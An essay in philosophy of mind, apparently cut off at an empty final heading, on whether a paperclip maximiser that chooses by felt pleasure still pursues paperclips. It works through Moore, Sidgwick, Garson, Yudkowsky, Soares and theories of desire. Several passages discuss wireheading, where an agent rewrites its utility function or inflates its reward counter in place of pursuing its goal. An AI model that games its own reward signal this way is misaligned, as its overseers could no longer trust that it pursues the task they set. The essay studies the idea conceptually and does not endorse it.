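# Whether a paperclip maximiser is still a paperclip maximiser when its goal is implemented through subjective pleasure

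## The question, and the four kinds of agent it concerns

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Writers on AI safety use it as a stock example of a capable agent with a goal that no human shares. The example does not depend on how the machine chooses. It may do arithmetic and feel nothing, or it may feel pleasure at the thought of each option, more pleasure the more paperclips it expects from that option, and take whichever option feels best. If it works by pleasure, it is not obvious whether it wants paperclips or pleasure. The same doubt arises about people, since pleasure accompanies so much of what they want. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether people pursue pleasure itself, or whether pleasure is only part of the mechanism by which they pursue other things.

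The paperclip version of the puzzle appeared in 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Muehlhauser, 2011) had argued that people desire more than pleasure. It cited neuroscience on the separate brain pathways for wanting and liking, and a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people are offered a machine that would give them lifelong bliss. Most say they would refuse it. A commenter named Uni rejected the title's claim, writing, "Everything we do, we do for pleasure alone," and adding only that people also act to avoid or lessen suffering.

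Uni argues that wanting something means liking the thought of it. A thought is itself a thing, so liking a thought is already liking something, and no want can exist without a liking that produces it. On this view, people who keep eating when they know they have had enough do so because the thought of eating more still pleases them.

Uni then considered a case that seems to refute this view. Suppose a person can save mankind only by taking a drug that erases the memory of having done so, causes two minutes of horrible suffering and then kills them. A person could reasonably take it, even though no pleasure would follow. Uni answered that the person still goes for what they like, because they like the thought of saving mankind. Uni added that the subconscious never quite believes the suffering is coming and keeps assuming that a pleasant thought leads to a pleasant situation.

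Another commenter, nshepperd, replied that in Uni's account something about an option makes the agent like the thought of it, and this liking makes the agent act. The liking seemed unnecessary, since the same action would follow if that feature of the option led to it directly. Uni had also left the feature unexplained, although it is where one would look to find out why saving mankind is pleasant to think about and letting it perish is not. When Uni objected to treating pleasure as dispensable, nshepperd answered that a program that feels pleasure when it considers an action that yields lots of paperclips, and that takes the action with the most pleasure attached, "is still a paperclip maximiser". Its designer could equally have made it associate options with colours and pick the brightest. Such a program could sensibly choose an action that darkens the room, because the brightness is part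 of how it chooses and is unrelated to the light in the room. Similarly, an agent can, without any error, find an option more pleasant to consider even though it will bring less pleasure later.

The two commenters disagree less than they seem to. nshepperd was willing to suppose that decisions run on feelings of pleasure, but denied that this makes pleasure the goal of those decisions. The colour analogy is effective because nobody is tempted to say that a machine wants brightness merely because it picks the brightest label. It shows that a signal can determine an agent's choices without being what the agent is after. But pleasure differs from colour in that people sometimes pursue it for its own sake, as nshepperd agreed. This leaves some room for Uni's view, because the analogy doesn't show that pleasure is merely a signal in every case where it determines a choice.

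Uni gave two different explanations of why a person takes the drug. In one, a pleasant thought moves the person, who expects nothing pleasant to follow. Uni's remark about the subconscious implies another, in which some part of the person predicts future pleasure and is badly wrong. nshepperd noticed the shift and asked what evidence in such a mistaken mind could point to maximal pleasure as its true preference.

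### Goals, procedures and utility functions

Suppose a machine can either build a factory, which has a nine in ten chance of making a million paperclips and otherwise makes none, or keep its old workshop, which is certain to make 200,000. The expected number of paperclips is the sum of each possible number multiplied by its probability. This is 900,000 for the factory and 200,000 for the workshop, so a paperclip maximiser builds the factory.

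A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. In the simplest case, the number is the count of paperclips. Yudkowsky's entry *Paperclip maximizer*, in LessWrong's reference wiki, uses a slightly richer version, in which utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A machine can calculate imperfectly and still meet this definition, as long as it always prefers, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

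That condition specifies what the machine prefers but not how it chooses. An agent's decision procedure is the internal process by which it chooses among its options, and very different procedures can fit the same utility function. A machine might store a number, a colour or a feeling for each option. nshepperd had this distinction in mind when accusing Uni of "confusing levels". On a literal reading, a machine that chooses by pleasure meets the wiki's condition as long as it gets more pleasure from options that it expects to produce more paperclips. Someone on Uni's side can accept that and still doubt that paperclips are the machine's ultimate goal.

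"Ultimately" has a fairly exact meaning in this debate. A terminal goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a means to something else. According to Justin Garson's *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016), a desire is instrumental if and only if the agent has it solely because the agent believes that satisfying it will promote the satisfaction of some other desire. Every other desire is ultimate. An ultimate desire would survive if the agent stopped believing that it served any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* makes much the same distinction between basic and non-basic desires.

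An ordinary paperclip maximiser values factories only as a means of making paperclips. It would seek matter, energy and scientific knowledge for the same reason, as Yudkowsky notes. If it learned that factories reduce the supply of paperclips, it would stop valuing factories. The puzzle is whether a machine whose goal is implemented through pleasure values paperclips themselves only as a means to that pleasure.

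Another comment in the 2011 thread shows what a terminal goal implies for an agent that can rewrite itself. The commenter imagines a machine whose utility is the number of paperclips in the world, and which could replace that utility function with an enormous fixed number. This would be wireheading, which means getting the internal signal of success directly, without bringing about what the signal was meant to track. The machine judges the replacement, like any other action, by how many paperclips would exist afterwards. There would be very few, so it keeps its original function. A machine that judged the replacement by the new function would accept it at once, and the commenter regards such a machine as a programming error. The example does not involve feelings, so it leaves open the harder question of what a machine would do if it enjoyed its success signal.

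### What pleasure can do in an agent

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described pain and pleasure as mankind's sovereign masters, and wrote that it is for them alone "to determine what we shall do". Readers usually take this as psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. But Garson points out that the image of sovereign masters is ambiguous, because pleasure might govern people without being what they desire. Pleasure can play at least three roles in an agent. It can determine which of the available options the agent chooses, train the agent's goals over time, or be the goal itself.

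The job nshepperd described is selection, in which the pleasure occurs during the decision and attaches to the thought of an option. The psychologist Karl Duncker closely described something like it in human beings. According to his *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving* (1941), to desire a thing is to imagine oneself in a situation that does not yet exist, find that situation pleasant, and feel drawn to make it real. Duncker contrasted this with what he called the pursuit of enjoyment, in which a person knows that a pleasure is available and plans to get it without feeling any of its appeal beforehand. His example was the gourmet who works up an appetite for the pleasure of satisfying it.

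Duncker denied that the pleasantness of an imagined situation is actual pleasure, even faint pleasure. An explorer dying of thirst in the desert finds the image of water indescribably attractive, but also finds it torture. On his view, a machine that feels real pleasure at the thought of a factory is therefore simpler than a human being. He also thought that pleasantness is part of what people desire when they desire a drink or a steak, so his description of how desire feels does not by itself support nshepperd's view.

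Training works on a longer timescale. Garson uses "reinforcement hedonism" for the view that a person's ultimate desires, whatever they are about, persist only because they are associated with pleasure. A parent may want a child to flourish for the child's sake, but on this view the desire would fade if nothing about it were ever pleasant. The pleasure explains why the parent still has the desire, even though the desire is about the child's welfare. Even an unfulfilled desire can persist this way, as when a monk goes on wanting sex all his life because he enjoys imagining it. Pleasure at the thought of something can therefore both select an option now and strengthen a goal over time.

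Pleasure is an agent's goal when the agent acts in order to have it. This is how philosophers usually understand psychological hedonism. Garson calls it "inferential" because, on this view, people reason about the pleasure their possible actions would bring. They want food, friends or power because they believe these will bring pleasure.

The division is older than Garson's terms for it. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, the psychologist McDougall distinguished three kinds of hedonism. In hedonism of the past, pleasure "stamps in" whatever activity it accompanied. In hedonism of the present, the pleasure or pain of the moment prompts action. In the traditional doctrine, people act for the sake of pleasure they foresee. These categories do not match Garson's exactly in every case. In McDougall's hedonism of the present, pleasure belongs mainly to what a person is already doing and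 makes them prolong it, whereas the pleasure in nshepperd's program belongs to an option the program has not yet taken.

### Four agents and one factory

Four imaginary agents keep these jobs apart. Each faces the choice between the factory and the workshop.

- The calculating agent computes expected paperclips and feels nothing. It builds the factory because 900,000 is more than 200,000.
- The pleasure-guided agent feels pleasure now at the thought of an option, in step with the paperclips it expects from it, and takes the most pleasant option. It builds the factory because the thought of the factory pleases it more than the thought of the workshop.
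- The pleasure-trained agent has goals that grew stronger or weaker over time with the pleasure it felt in connection with them. It builds the factory because a long history of enjoying paperclips has left it wanting them for their own sake, and the factory promises more of them.
- The pleasure-seeking agent predicts its own future pleasure and takes the option that promises most of it. It builds the factory because it expects to enjoy a large stock of paperclips more than a small one.

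The machine in nshepperd's comment is the pleasure-guided agent. Uni described a person much like it, who is moved by liking the thought of things, but then drew a conclusion that better fits the pleasure-seeking agent. Real creatures may well be mixtures. For instance, the pleasure-trained agent might also feel pleasure while it deliberates. Being trained through pleasure neither implies this nor rules it out.

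All four agents build the factory, and they could keep making the same choices as long as the option that makes the most paperclips also brings the most pleasure. During that time, an observer could not tell them apart by their choices. They differ in what they would do if the option that made the most paperclips no longer brought the most pleasure. Suppose the factory would still produce its paperclips but would leave the machine miserable for the rest of its existence, which is roughly an industrial version of Uni's drug. The calculating agent would still build it, while the pleasure-seeking agent would stay in the workshop if it expected to be happier there.

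Garson's mark of an ultimate desire suggests a different test, which is to persuade the machine that paperclips will never please it again. The pleasure-seeking agent then stops wanting paperclips, but the pleasure-trained agent still wants them because its desire never depended on a belief about pleasure. That desire may fade later if the pleasure really does stop.

In the pleasure-guided agent, two kinds of pleasure could stop matching the paperclips. One is the pleasure the machine will have afterwards, as in the miserable factory. The other is the pleasure it feels while deciding, as would happen if someone tampered with the machine so that the thought of drawing pins pleased it most. nshepperd's argument covers only the pleasure that comes afterwards.

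A complete list of such choices would not end the argument either. Uni and nshepperd both expected the person in the story to take the drug and save mankind, but they disagreed about the person's goal in taking it. Settling that requires both the facts about what an agent would choose and some account of how those facts bear on what its goal is.

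## Arguments about what a desire is for

Uni's claim that people do everything for pleasure has a precedent in *Utilitarianism* (1863), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill argued that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. His case rested partly on the psychological claim that it is impossible to desire anything except "in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant". In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore took this to be one of the two propositions on which Mill's position depended.

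The pleasure-guided agent fits the formula exactly, because it is more attracted to an option the more pleasant it finds the thought of that option. If the formula shows that people want only pleasure, it shows the same about the agent.

What the formula shows depends on the meaning of "pleasant". Henry Sidgwick noticed in *The Methods of Ethics* that Mill had also described desiring a thing and finding it pleasant as two names for one psychological fact. In that case, nobody would need the careful self-observation Mill recommended to check that people desire things in proportion to their pleasantness, because denying it would be a contradiction. Sidgwick blamed an ambiguity in ordinary speech. When we say people do "as they please", we usually mean only that they choose freely. The claim is true by definition if "pleasant" just means "attractive to the will", but if the word names a particular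 kind of feeling, the claim could be false and needs an argument.

On the trivial reading, even the calculating agent finds the factory pleasant, although it feels nothing, so that reading doesn't help distinguish the four agents. If pleasure is instead a feeling, the agents do differ, and the formula is true of the pleasure-guided agent by definition. But it doesn't follow that this agent desires pleasure, because the phrase "the idea of it is pleasant" is ambiguous in another way.

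### A pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure

F. H. Bradley, a nineteenth-century British philosopher, distinguished a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure. A thought is pleasant if having it feels good, whatever it is about. A parent can enjoy thinking about a daughter's graduation without thinking about enjoyment. The thought of a pleasure is about enjoyment, and it may feel bad. Someone on a strict diet may be miserable at the thought of how much they would enjoy a slice of cake.

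Moore used Bradley's distinction to explain how pleasure could cause every desire without being what anyone desires. His example is a man who wants a glass of port. The idea of drinking it gives the man pleasure before he drinks, and this pleasure helps to produce the beginning of activity that we call desire. Moore was willing to grant that some actual pleasure is among the causes of every desire, and even of every mental activity, though he did not assert that this was correct psychology. The hedonist instead claims that the man wants the pleasure he expects to get from the port.

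Both sides can say that the man wants the port "because of pleasure". The hedonist means the pleasure the man hopes to get from the port, while Moore would mean the pleasure he already takes in the thought of it. Moore thought this ambiguity was the main reason people believe psychological hedonism.

His argument also needs a definition, which Moore gives in his summing-up. The object of a desire is the thing whose idea causes the desire. With that in place, the argument has four steps:

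1. The object of a desire is whatever the idea that causes it is an idea of.
2. When the man wants port, the idea that causes his desire is the idea of drinking port.
3. The idea works by exciting a pleasure, but it is not an idea of that pleasure.
4. So the man wants the port, even if he would never have wanted it without the pleasure.

The same argument, with paperclips in place of the port, gives nshepperd's verdict on the pleasure-guided agent. When the machine thinks of the factory, it is thinking of 900,000 expected paperclips. That thought causes pleasure, and the pleasure moves the machine to act, but the thought is about paperclips.

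Moore adds that the present pleasure can't be what the man wants, because he already has it and people want what they don't have. But people often want to keep what they have, and Sidgwick thought that pleasure by its nature prompts us to prolong it. The machine might therefore be acting to prolong its pleasant thought. However, a machine that wanted this would do better to sit in the workshop and imagine factories than to build one. The pleasure-guided agent has no such tendency, because the thought of sitting and imagining factories pleases it very little when daydreaming makes no paperclips.

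### Wine and wormwood

So far Moore has shown that pleasure can cause a desire without being its object. He also argued, for two reasons, that pleasure is not the only thing people desire. First, we often pursue a thing without thinking about whether it will please us. Second, even if the man expects pleasure from his port, Moore argues, pleasure can't be the whole object of his desire. A desire for pleasure alone has no particular direction, so it might as easily lead him to take wormwood, a very bitter herb. To reach for the port, he must also have the port in mind, and the idea of it must control what he does.

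This is a much weaker argument than the one about the port, because the hedonist has an easy answer. The man wants pleasure, and he reaches for the wine because he believes that it will please him and wormwood won't. A person who needs cash walks to the bank and not to the swimming pool, but we don't conclude that they want the bank for its own sake. In the same way, the pleasure-seeking agent builds a paperclip factory and not a drawing-pin factory because it expects to enjoy paperclips more. The idea of paperclips controls its behaviour at every stage, but it wants them only as a means to pleasure.

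Moore's wormwood example refutes the claim that people never desire anything except pleasure, even as a means. Few hedonists need that claim, because theirs is about ultimate desires, and to test it we have to change the example. Suppose the man learns that a doctored glass of wormwood would give him the same pleasure he expects from the port, with the same after-effects and at the same price. If pleasure is all he ultimately wants, he should be indifferent between the two glasses, so a preference for the port would show that he wants something besides the pleasure. We can't work out which he would do by analysing the concept of desire.

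Mill admitted that people desire virtue, and often money, for their own sake, but explained that these things had become part of their happiness. Moore was scathing about this explanation, because Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are not part of anyone's feelings. He thought Mill had blurred the difference between a means to an end and a part of it.

A hedonist can keep part of Mill's reply. Garson allows that a hedonist may desire a thing in the belief that having it partly constitutes pleasure, as someone might believe that health is part of happiness. This is coherent for health and perhaps for virtue, but not for paperclips, which are outside the machine. The hedonist about paperclips has to say that they are a means to pleasure, and accept whatever follows when they no longer produce it.

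### Pleasures that presuppose a desire

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman whose *Fifteen Sermons* appeared in 1726, tried to show that no one could desire pleasure alone. He argued that winning an election or seeing a rival fail pleases people because they already wanted it to happen. In his view, the pleasure consists in an appetite or affection getting its object, so a person must first want something other than the pleasure. If people had no desires for external things, they would have nothing to take pleasure in, and so nothing to pursue out of self-love.

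Sidgwick agreed with Butler's conclusion but thought Butler had overstated the case. Many pleasures of sight, hearing and smell come without any previous desire that we can detect, as when a person enjoys the scent of a flower they had no wish to smell. Sidgwick found it quite conceivable that a creature's basic desires might all aim at such pleasures.

Butler's argument therefore raises the question of how the pleasure-seeking agent came to enjoy paperclips. If a big pile of paperclips pleases it because it already wanted paperclips, then it isn't purely a pleasure-seeker. But its designer may have made it enjoy the sight of paperclips directly, as we enjoy a scent. Then it can pursue that enjoyment and care about nothing else. So a pure pleasure-seeker is possible, provided that its pleasures don't depend on already wanting the things that please it.

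Since no argument of this form rules out hedonism, Sidgwick used examples and asked readers to look carefully at their own minds. He thought that hunger is an impulse to eat, and that the pleasure of eating is the object of a separate desire. The two can prompt different behaviour. Like Duncker's gourmet, Sidgwick's gourmand works up an appetite for the sake of the pleasure, and he sometimes holds back from eating to make the pleasure last.

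Sidgwick made a similar argument about the idea that desire is really an aversion to present discomfort. Someone who wanted only to end the discomfort of an unfulfilled desire could do so by getting rid of the desire. People sometimes try this, but it is clearly different from trying to get what they desire. A machine pained by a shortage of paperclips could likewise either make more paperclips or stop minding the shortage.

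Sidgwick's best example is an ordinary game. Before it starts, a player usually doesn't care about winning and wants the pleasant excitement of the contest. But the contest is exciting only if the player comes to want victory while playing, so the player takes on a temporary desire to win for the sake of pleasure. Sidgwick saw the same pattern in people who take up scientific or charitable work to relieve boredom and end up caring about the results. He used the term "fundamental paradox of hedonism" for the general point that an impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim when it is too dominant. People most enjoy a chase, a piece of research or a work of art when they aren't thinking about their own enjoyment.

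If the pleasure-seeking agent's enjoyments were like a player's, it would get more pleasure from paperclips by wanting them for their own sake, so it would have a hedonistic reason to give itself that desire. The result might be a machine that really wanted paperclips and had acquired the desire for the sake of pleasure. Sidgwick similarly said that a desire to do good to others may have a purely egoistic origin and still be a desire for their good.

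Sidgwick's examples are persuasive about what people consciously want, but the method is weak because a hedonist can reply that people aim at pleasure unconsciously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most accounts of motivational hedonism, its name for psychological hedonism, include both conscious and unconscious desires. Uni made much the same argument in the remark about the subconscious.

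Sidgwick conceded that an unconscious aim at pleasure is hard to disprove, but replied that it is also hard to prove. Getting what we want normally brings pleasure, but it has many other results too, and without introspective evidence it is hard to identify one of them as the aim. If we set consciousness aside and study the human body only as a moving organism, the most natural candidate for its "end" is the survival of the individual or the species. The hedonist takes the feeling of pleasure from introspection and the idea of a universal aim from outside observation, but neither source supports the claim that pleasure is the universal aim. This is a good reply to someone who assumes an unconscious aim without evidence, but it doesn't rule out finding evidence, which might be possible in a machine whose workings we can inspect.

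### What a desire is about, and what keeps it going

Sidgwick answered another hedonist reply, that our first desires were all for pleasure and our other desires grew out of them by association. He saw no evidence of this in children, who seemed to him less calculating about pleasure than adults. He also thought that how desires began had little bearing on the question of what people want now.

Garson distinguishes inferential hedonism, which concerns what ultimate desires are about, from reinforcement hedonism, which concerns what maintains them. This lets a hedonist hold that pleasure maintains a desire without concluding that the desire is about pleasure. Garson compares the process to natural selection among a person's desires, in which those associated with pleasure persist and the others die out. The pleasure has to occur, but the person need not believe that it will.

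Someone may love to imagine taking revenge, know that the real thing would be no fun, and want it anyway. Reinforcement hedonism easily explains this, since the pleasure of imagining revenge is enough to sustain the desire. Inferential hedonism has more difficulty explaining it. The same is true of Garson's medical example, in which some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may realise this. Garson notes that these cases don't refute inferential hedonism, because nobody has clearly documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it at all.

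Garson thinks this still counts as hedonism, because on either theory a desire would disappear if its link with pleasure broke, or if the person came to believe that it had. This gives Uni some support, since pleasure could in this sense underlie everything people do. Garson is less confident that pleasure is the only thing that maintains ultimate desires, and admits to having no argument that rules out other mechanisms. But this doesn't matter for the pleasure-trained agent, since we have supposed that pleasure shaped its goals.

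Moore's and Garson's arguments are similar enough to confuse, but they apply to different machines. In Moore's, pleasure helps select what the agent does now, while in Garson's it trains the agent by determining which of its desires last.

A newly built pleasure-guided agent has no history of enjoying paperclips, so Garson's account of how desires persist does not apply to it, but Moore's argument applies even to its first decision. A pleasure-trained agent may feel nothing while it deliberates. In that case there is no pleasure for Moore's argument to explain away, and we need Garson's point that a desire can exist because of past pleasure without being a desire for pleasure.

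The arguments also have different weaknesses. If someone tampers with the pleasure-guided agent so that the thought of drawing pins pleases it most, it wants drawing pins by Moore's definition. We can use his argument to identify what the agent desires at a given time, but not to show that it will keep desiring the same thing. The pleasure-trained agent would still want paperclips after such a change, at least for a while.

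The test in the previous section was to persuade a machine that paperclips will never please it again and see whether it stops wanting them. Garson reports a hedonist reply that raises a problem for this test. The philosopher Stephen Stich, answering an evolutionary argument against hedonism from Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, described a parent who cares for children only because of a belief, which no evidence can dislodge, that doing so will bring pleasure. Such a parent could be as devoted as one who loves the children for their own sake. A pleasure-seeking agent with an equally stubborn belief about paperclips would pass our test, because we could never persuade it that paperclips would stop pleasing it. Its goal would still be pleasure, but to discover this we would have to find the belief inside the machine or break it.

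### The mother and the truck

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) expresses the old distinction in terms of decision theory. A simple decision-maker has a list of actions and outcomes, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a utility for each outcome. It calculates the expected utility of an action just as the paperclip maximiser calculates expected paperclips. Yudkowsky's example is a person whose sister has pneumonia. The sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These are also the expected utilities of the two actions, so the person gives her the penicillin.

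Yudkowsky distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions. Both are numbers, but they are different things, just as temperature and wind speed are. He then imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for her own happiness, and that what she really wants is to believe he is doing well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher hesitates, then replies that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to that decision.

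Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programming term for supplying one kind of data where another is required. The philosopher moved from a claim about which outcomes the mother values to a claim about a feeling attached to one of her actions. In the pleasure-guided agent, felt pleasure plays the role of expected utility: it attaches to options and determines which one the agent takes. The agent's utility function counts paperclips. Someone who concludes that the machine is after pleasure because it takes the most pleasant option makes the philosopher's mistake, which is also the confusion Moore described between "pleasure here" and "pleasure there".

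Yudkowsky also argues that the mother is aiming at her son's survival, even if she can respond only to what is in her own head. She has to imagine him alive to save him, and she does this in her head, but what she imagines is her son. To aim at her own state of mind, she would have to prefer futures in which she pictures him alive, whether or not he is. We could test this by asking whether she would accept a drug that left her happily convinced of his safety while the truck hit him.

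The charge of type error is fair against this philosopher, who changes the subject halfway through. A more careful hedonist can avoid it by including feelings among the outcomes from the start. Perhaps the mother foresees a lifetime of grief if she stands still and a second of relief if she jumps, and prefers the second of relief. That is a preference between outcomes, so it fits the formalism. Sidgwick allowed that some sacrifices might be like this, with one high satisfaction outweighing every other pleasure. He thought that in other cases people make the sacrifice knowing they will lose more pleasure than they gain. I see no way to decide by logic which description fits the mother, and the story doesn't include the facts that would settle it.

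*For the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (Cooijmans, 2014) is a hedonist reply to Yudkowsky. Cooijmans spends hours clicking aimlessly around Facebook, which brings more pain than pleasure, and sees no reason to call whatever causes this a terminal value. The mother, Cooijmans argues, is likewise acting on tendencies that evolution gave her. Cooijmans denies that terminal values have to explain behaviour, since if they did, the only one would be the spread of one's genes. Cooijmans can no more imagine something valuable that is neither pleasant nor painful than imagine two and two making three, and holds that even chocolate ice cream has no value apart from the experience of eating and liking it.

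This position is consistent, but it defends a different kind of hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claim that only pleasure and pain move us from the claim that only they have value or disvalue. Cooijmans gives up the first claim and keeps the second. Someone could agree that a world full of unenjoyed paperclips is worthless and still hold that the machine is trying to bring it about. The remark about genes also supports Moore. If the cause of a desire were its object, there would be no reason to stop at pleasure, and we would have to say that the mother jumped in order to spread her genes.

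### The robot that collects stamps

Nate Soares, a writer on AI safety, illustrates the same mistake with a parable about a robot. Some naive philosophers find that the robot always chooses whatever will leave it with the most stamps, so they call it a stamp collector. Then they discover that it runs on a program that tracks its stamps only through sensors and an internal model. One philosopher concludes that the robot can't be trying to get stamps, because they are outside its head, so it must be trying to raise the stamp counter in its memory.

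Soares finds two errors in the philosophers' argument. First, the program has no more privileged access to its memory than to its inventory, and it can affect both, but the philosophers picture a little person inside the robot who can reach the memory and not the stamps. Second, they explain why the robot chooses stamps by saying that it chooses high counter readings, which leaves choice itself unexplained. A real explanation would be that the program predicts how many stamps each action would produce and outputs the action with the highest prediction. One could also build a robot that predicts the future reading of its counter and picks the action that raises it most. Soares regards the claim that a robot works this way as a more complicated hypothesis, which we can test.

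In the story, someone tests the robot by offering it a choice between one stamp and no stamps with ten added to its counter. The robot takes the stamp. It does the same when the addition is unimaginably large, and when the offer is to set the counter to its maximum. The philosophers respond by deciding that refusing the offer must have a quality of "stampyness", and later that the robot gets an instant dose of "micro-stampyness" at the moment of choice. When they meet a human mother who jumps in front of a car to save her child, they start to explain her action by the micro-pleasure of choosing to jump.

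This reply works well against people who invent hidden pleasures to save a theory. It works less well against Uni, because the pleasure-guided agent's micro-pleasure is real, since we have stipulated that the agent feels most pleased by the option it takes. The philosophers' mistake here would be to suppose that the agent chooses the option in order to have the feeling. A pleasure-guided stamp collector offered a stamp or a higher counter reading would take the stamp, because the thought of a stamp is what pleases it.

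The robot behaves this way because Soares wrote it to. A robot that took the counter reading every time is just as possible, and the philosophers would have been right about that robot. The parable shows that an agent can choose by means of something in its head without caring only about things in its head.

### The premise that does the work

Moore, Yudkowsky and Soares all rely on the premise that an agent's goal depends on what its evaluations are about, not on the inner event that turns an evaluation into an action. On this premise, the pleasure-guided agent can still be a paperclip maximiser even if pleasure causes every choice it makes. Anyone who rejects the premise has to explain why pleasure should be that agent's goal when brightness is not the goal of nshepperd's machine, which picks the brightest colour. It isn't enough to say that pleasure is good in itself and brightness isn't,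 because a machine can fail to pursue what would be good for it to have.

Even if we grant the premise, we need to know what the machine's thoughts are about. Moore could start from the idea of drinking port because a man who wants port can tell us what he has in mind. Suppose an engineer opens the pleasure-guided agent and finds a state that grows more intense with every extra paperclip an option promises. The state may respond to the thought of paperclips, of seeing paperclips, or of enjoying them. Its intensity will be the same on all three descriptions as long as the machine always sees and enjoys the paperclips it makes, so we are assuming the first description when we call the state a pleasure "at the thought of paperclips".

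The machine might also want more than one thing. Moore denied only that pleasure was the whole object of the desire for port, and Garson allows an agent several ultimate desires, which may conflict. A machine could want paperclips and also want to enjoy them, and would then give up some paperclips for enough enjoyment. It would be neither a paperclip maximiser by the strict definition nor a pure pleasure-seeker. How to interpret such a machine depends on what a desire is, and philosophers disagree about whether wanting something is a disposition to act to get it or a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of it.

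## What makes something an agent's goal: theories of desire and of utility

Whether a machine wants paperclips depends partly on what wanting is. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, found three main answers among philosophers who study desire as part of the natural world. Some think desires are essentially what leads to action, others that their essence is pleasure, and others that they are what makes learning from rewards possible. In people, action, pleasure and learning usually go together. Someone who wants tea will tend to make some, enjoy the thought of it, and remember which shop sold the good kind. The four agents separate these three features. The calculating agent acts without pleasure, and its definition doesn't require it to learn.

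### Wanting as a tendency to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Philosophers often call this the motivational theory. In this simple form, it implies that people who stutter want to stutter, so its defenders say instead that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this view, a person can want a mango without going out for one, as long as they would get one if it were less trouble.

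The calculating agent easily qualifies, because it builds a factory if it believes that factories make paperclips and would demolish the factory if it came to believe the opposite. The pleasure-guided agent has the same disposition, so it wants paperclips in the same sense, whatever feeling precedes its choice. It wouldn't press a button that made all its thoughts delightful but produced no paperclips, just as Soares's robot refused a higher counter reading, so it doesn't also want the feeling.

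The pleasure-seeking agent presses the button, and its desire for paperclips is only instrumental.

One difficulty for the motivational theory is that beliefs can also dispose us to act. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nervousness, serves that way. The player doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing action, which the player's belief does not. Suppose a designer built a state into a machine to bring about paperclips, and someone later tampered with it so that it brings about drawing pins. If the designer's purpose fixes the state's function, this reply oddly implies that the machine may still want paperclips and be failing to get them. By Moore's definition, however, it now wants drawing pins.

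### Wanting as a tendency to feel pleasure

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and cannot act, but who think, feel and care a great deal about the local weather. If they can want sunshine, a disposition to act isn't necessary for desire. Strawson suggested that desire has more to do with being pleased when something comes about than with being disposed to bring it about.

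In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies develops this into a theory that reduces desire to pleasure. Some desires disappear when we learn that they will be satisfied. In one of the paper's examples, Charlotte wants to see an obscure sport again, but she would lose interest if she learned either that she would or that she wouldn't. So believing that she will see it doesn't tend to please her, but she does enjoy imagining it. Smithies therefore proposes that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it, or displeasure in its absence when one imagines that. On this theory, greater pleasure means a stronger desire.

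This is almost the definition of the pleasure-guided agent. On this theory, that agent desires paperclips, because desiring them is taking pleasure in the thought of them. Uni was therefore right that wanting a thing means liking the thought of it, but wrong to conclude that people want only pleasure. Smithies explicitly denies that the theory leads to psychological hedonism. Parents can take pleasure in caring for their children without doing it for the pleasure.

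The calculating agent, by contrast, feels nothing when it represents a world full of paperclips, and on this view it has no desires at all if it has no capacity for pleasure. Smithies accepts this consequence for what the philosopher David Chalmers calls Vulcans, conscious beings with no pleasure, pain or emotion. So the textbook paperclip maximiser may want nothing. The machine that seemed a doubtful case because it ran on pleasure, which nshepperd had treated as a replaceable part, really does want paperclips.

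The pleasure-seeking agent predicts its future pleasure, but the prediction need not be pleasant. Duncker described people who plan for an enjoyment without feeling any of its appeal beforehand. If the agent likewise feels no appeal when it imagines its future pleasure, then on Smithies's theory it pursues pleasure without desiring it.

### Pleasant toes

Smithies imagines someone with a neural quirk who gets pleasant sensations in their toes whenever they imagine rain. This person doesn't thereby want rain, because the thought of rain causes them pleasure without their taking pleasure in the rain.

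The example matters for paperclips because nshepperd's program merely had pleasure "attached" to its options, which a designer could implement in two ways. In one, the machine finds the prospect of 900,000 paperclips itself delightful. In the other, it considers the prospect without pleasure, then gets a warm bodily sensation that is stronger for larger numbers of paperclips, and picks the option that produces the strongest sensation. Both machines build the factory, and on the motivational theory both want paperclips, but on Smithies's theory the second doesn't, however much pleasure it feels.

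It is hard to say what distinguishes the two machines. One possible criterion comes from *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025), which holds that to take pleasure in something is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares caused someone pleasure through some strange causal chain, that person would not be taking pleasure in solar flares. But someone who daydreams happily about owning a flying car does take pleasure in owning one, though the car doesn't exist. This criterion distinguishes the glowing machine from the other if its glow is a separate experience that represents only the casing. But an engineer who finds a thought and a pleasure occurring together would still have to work out whether they make up one experience or two.

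### How good is the case for the hedonic theory?

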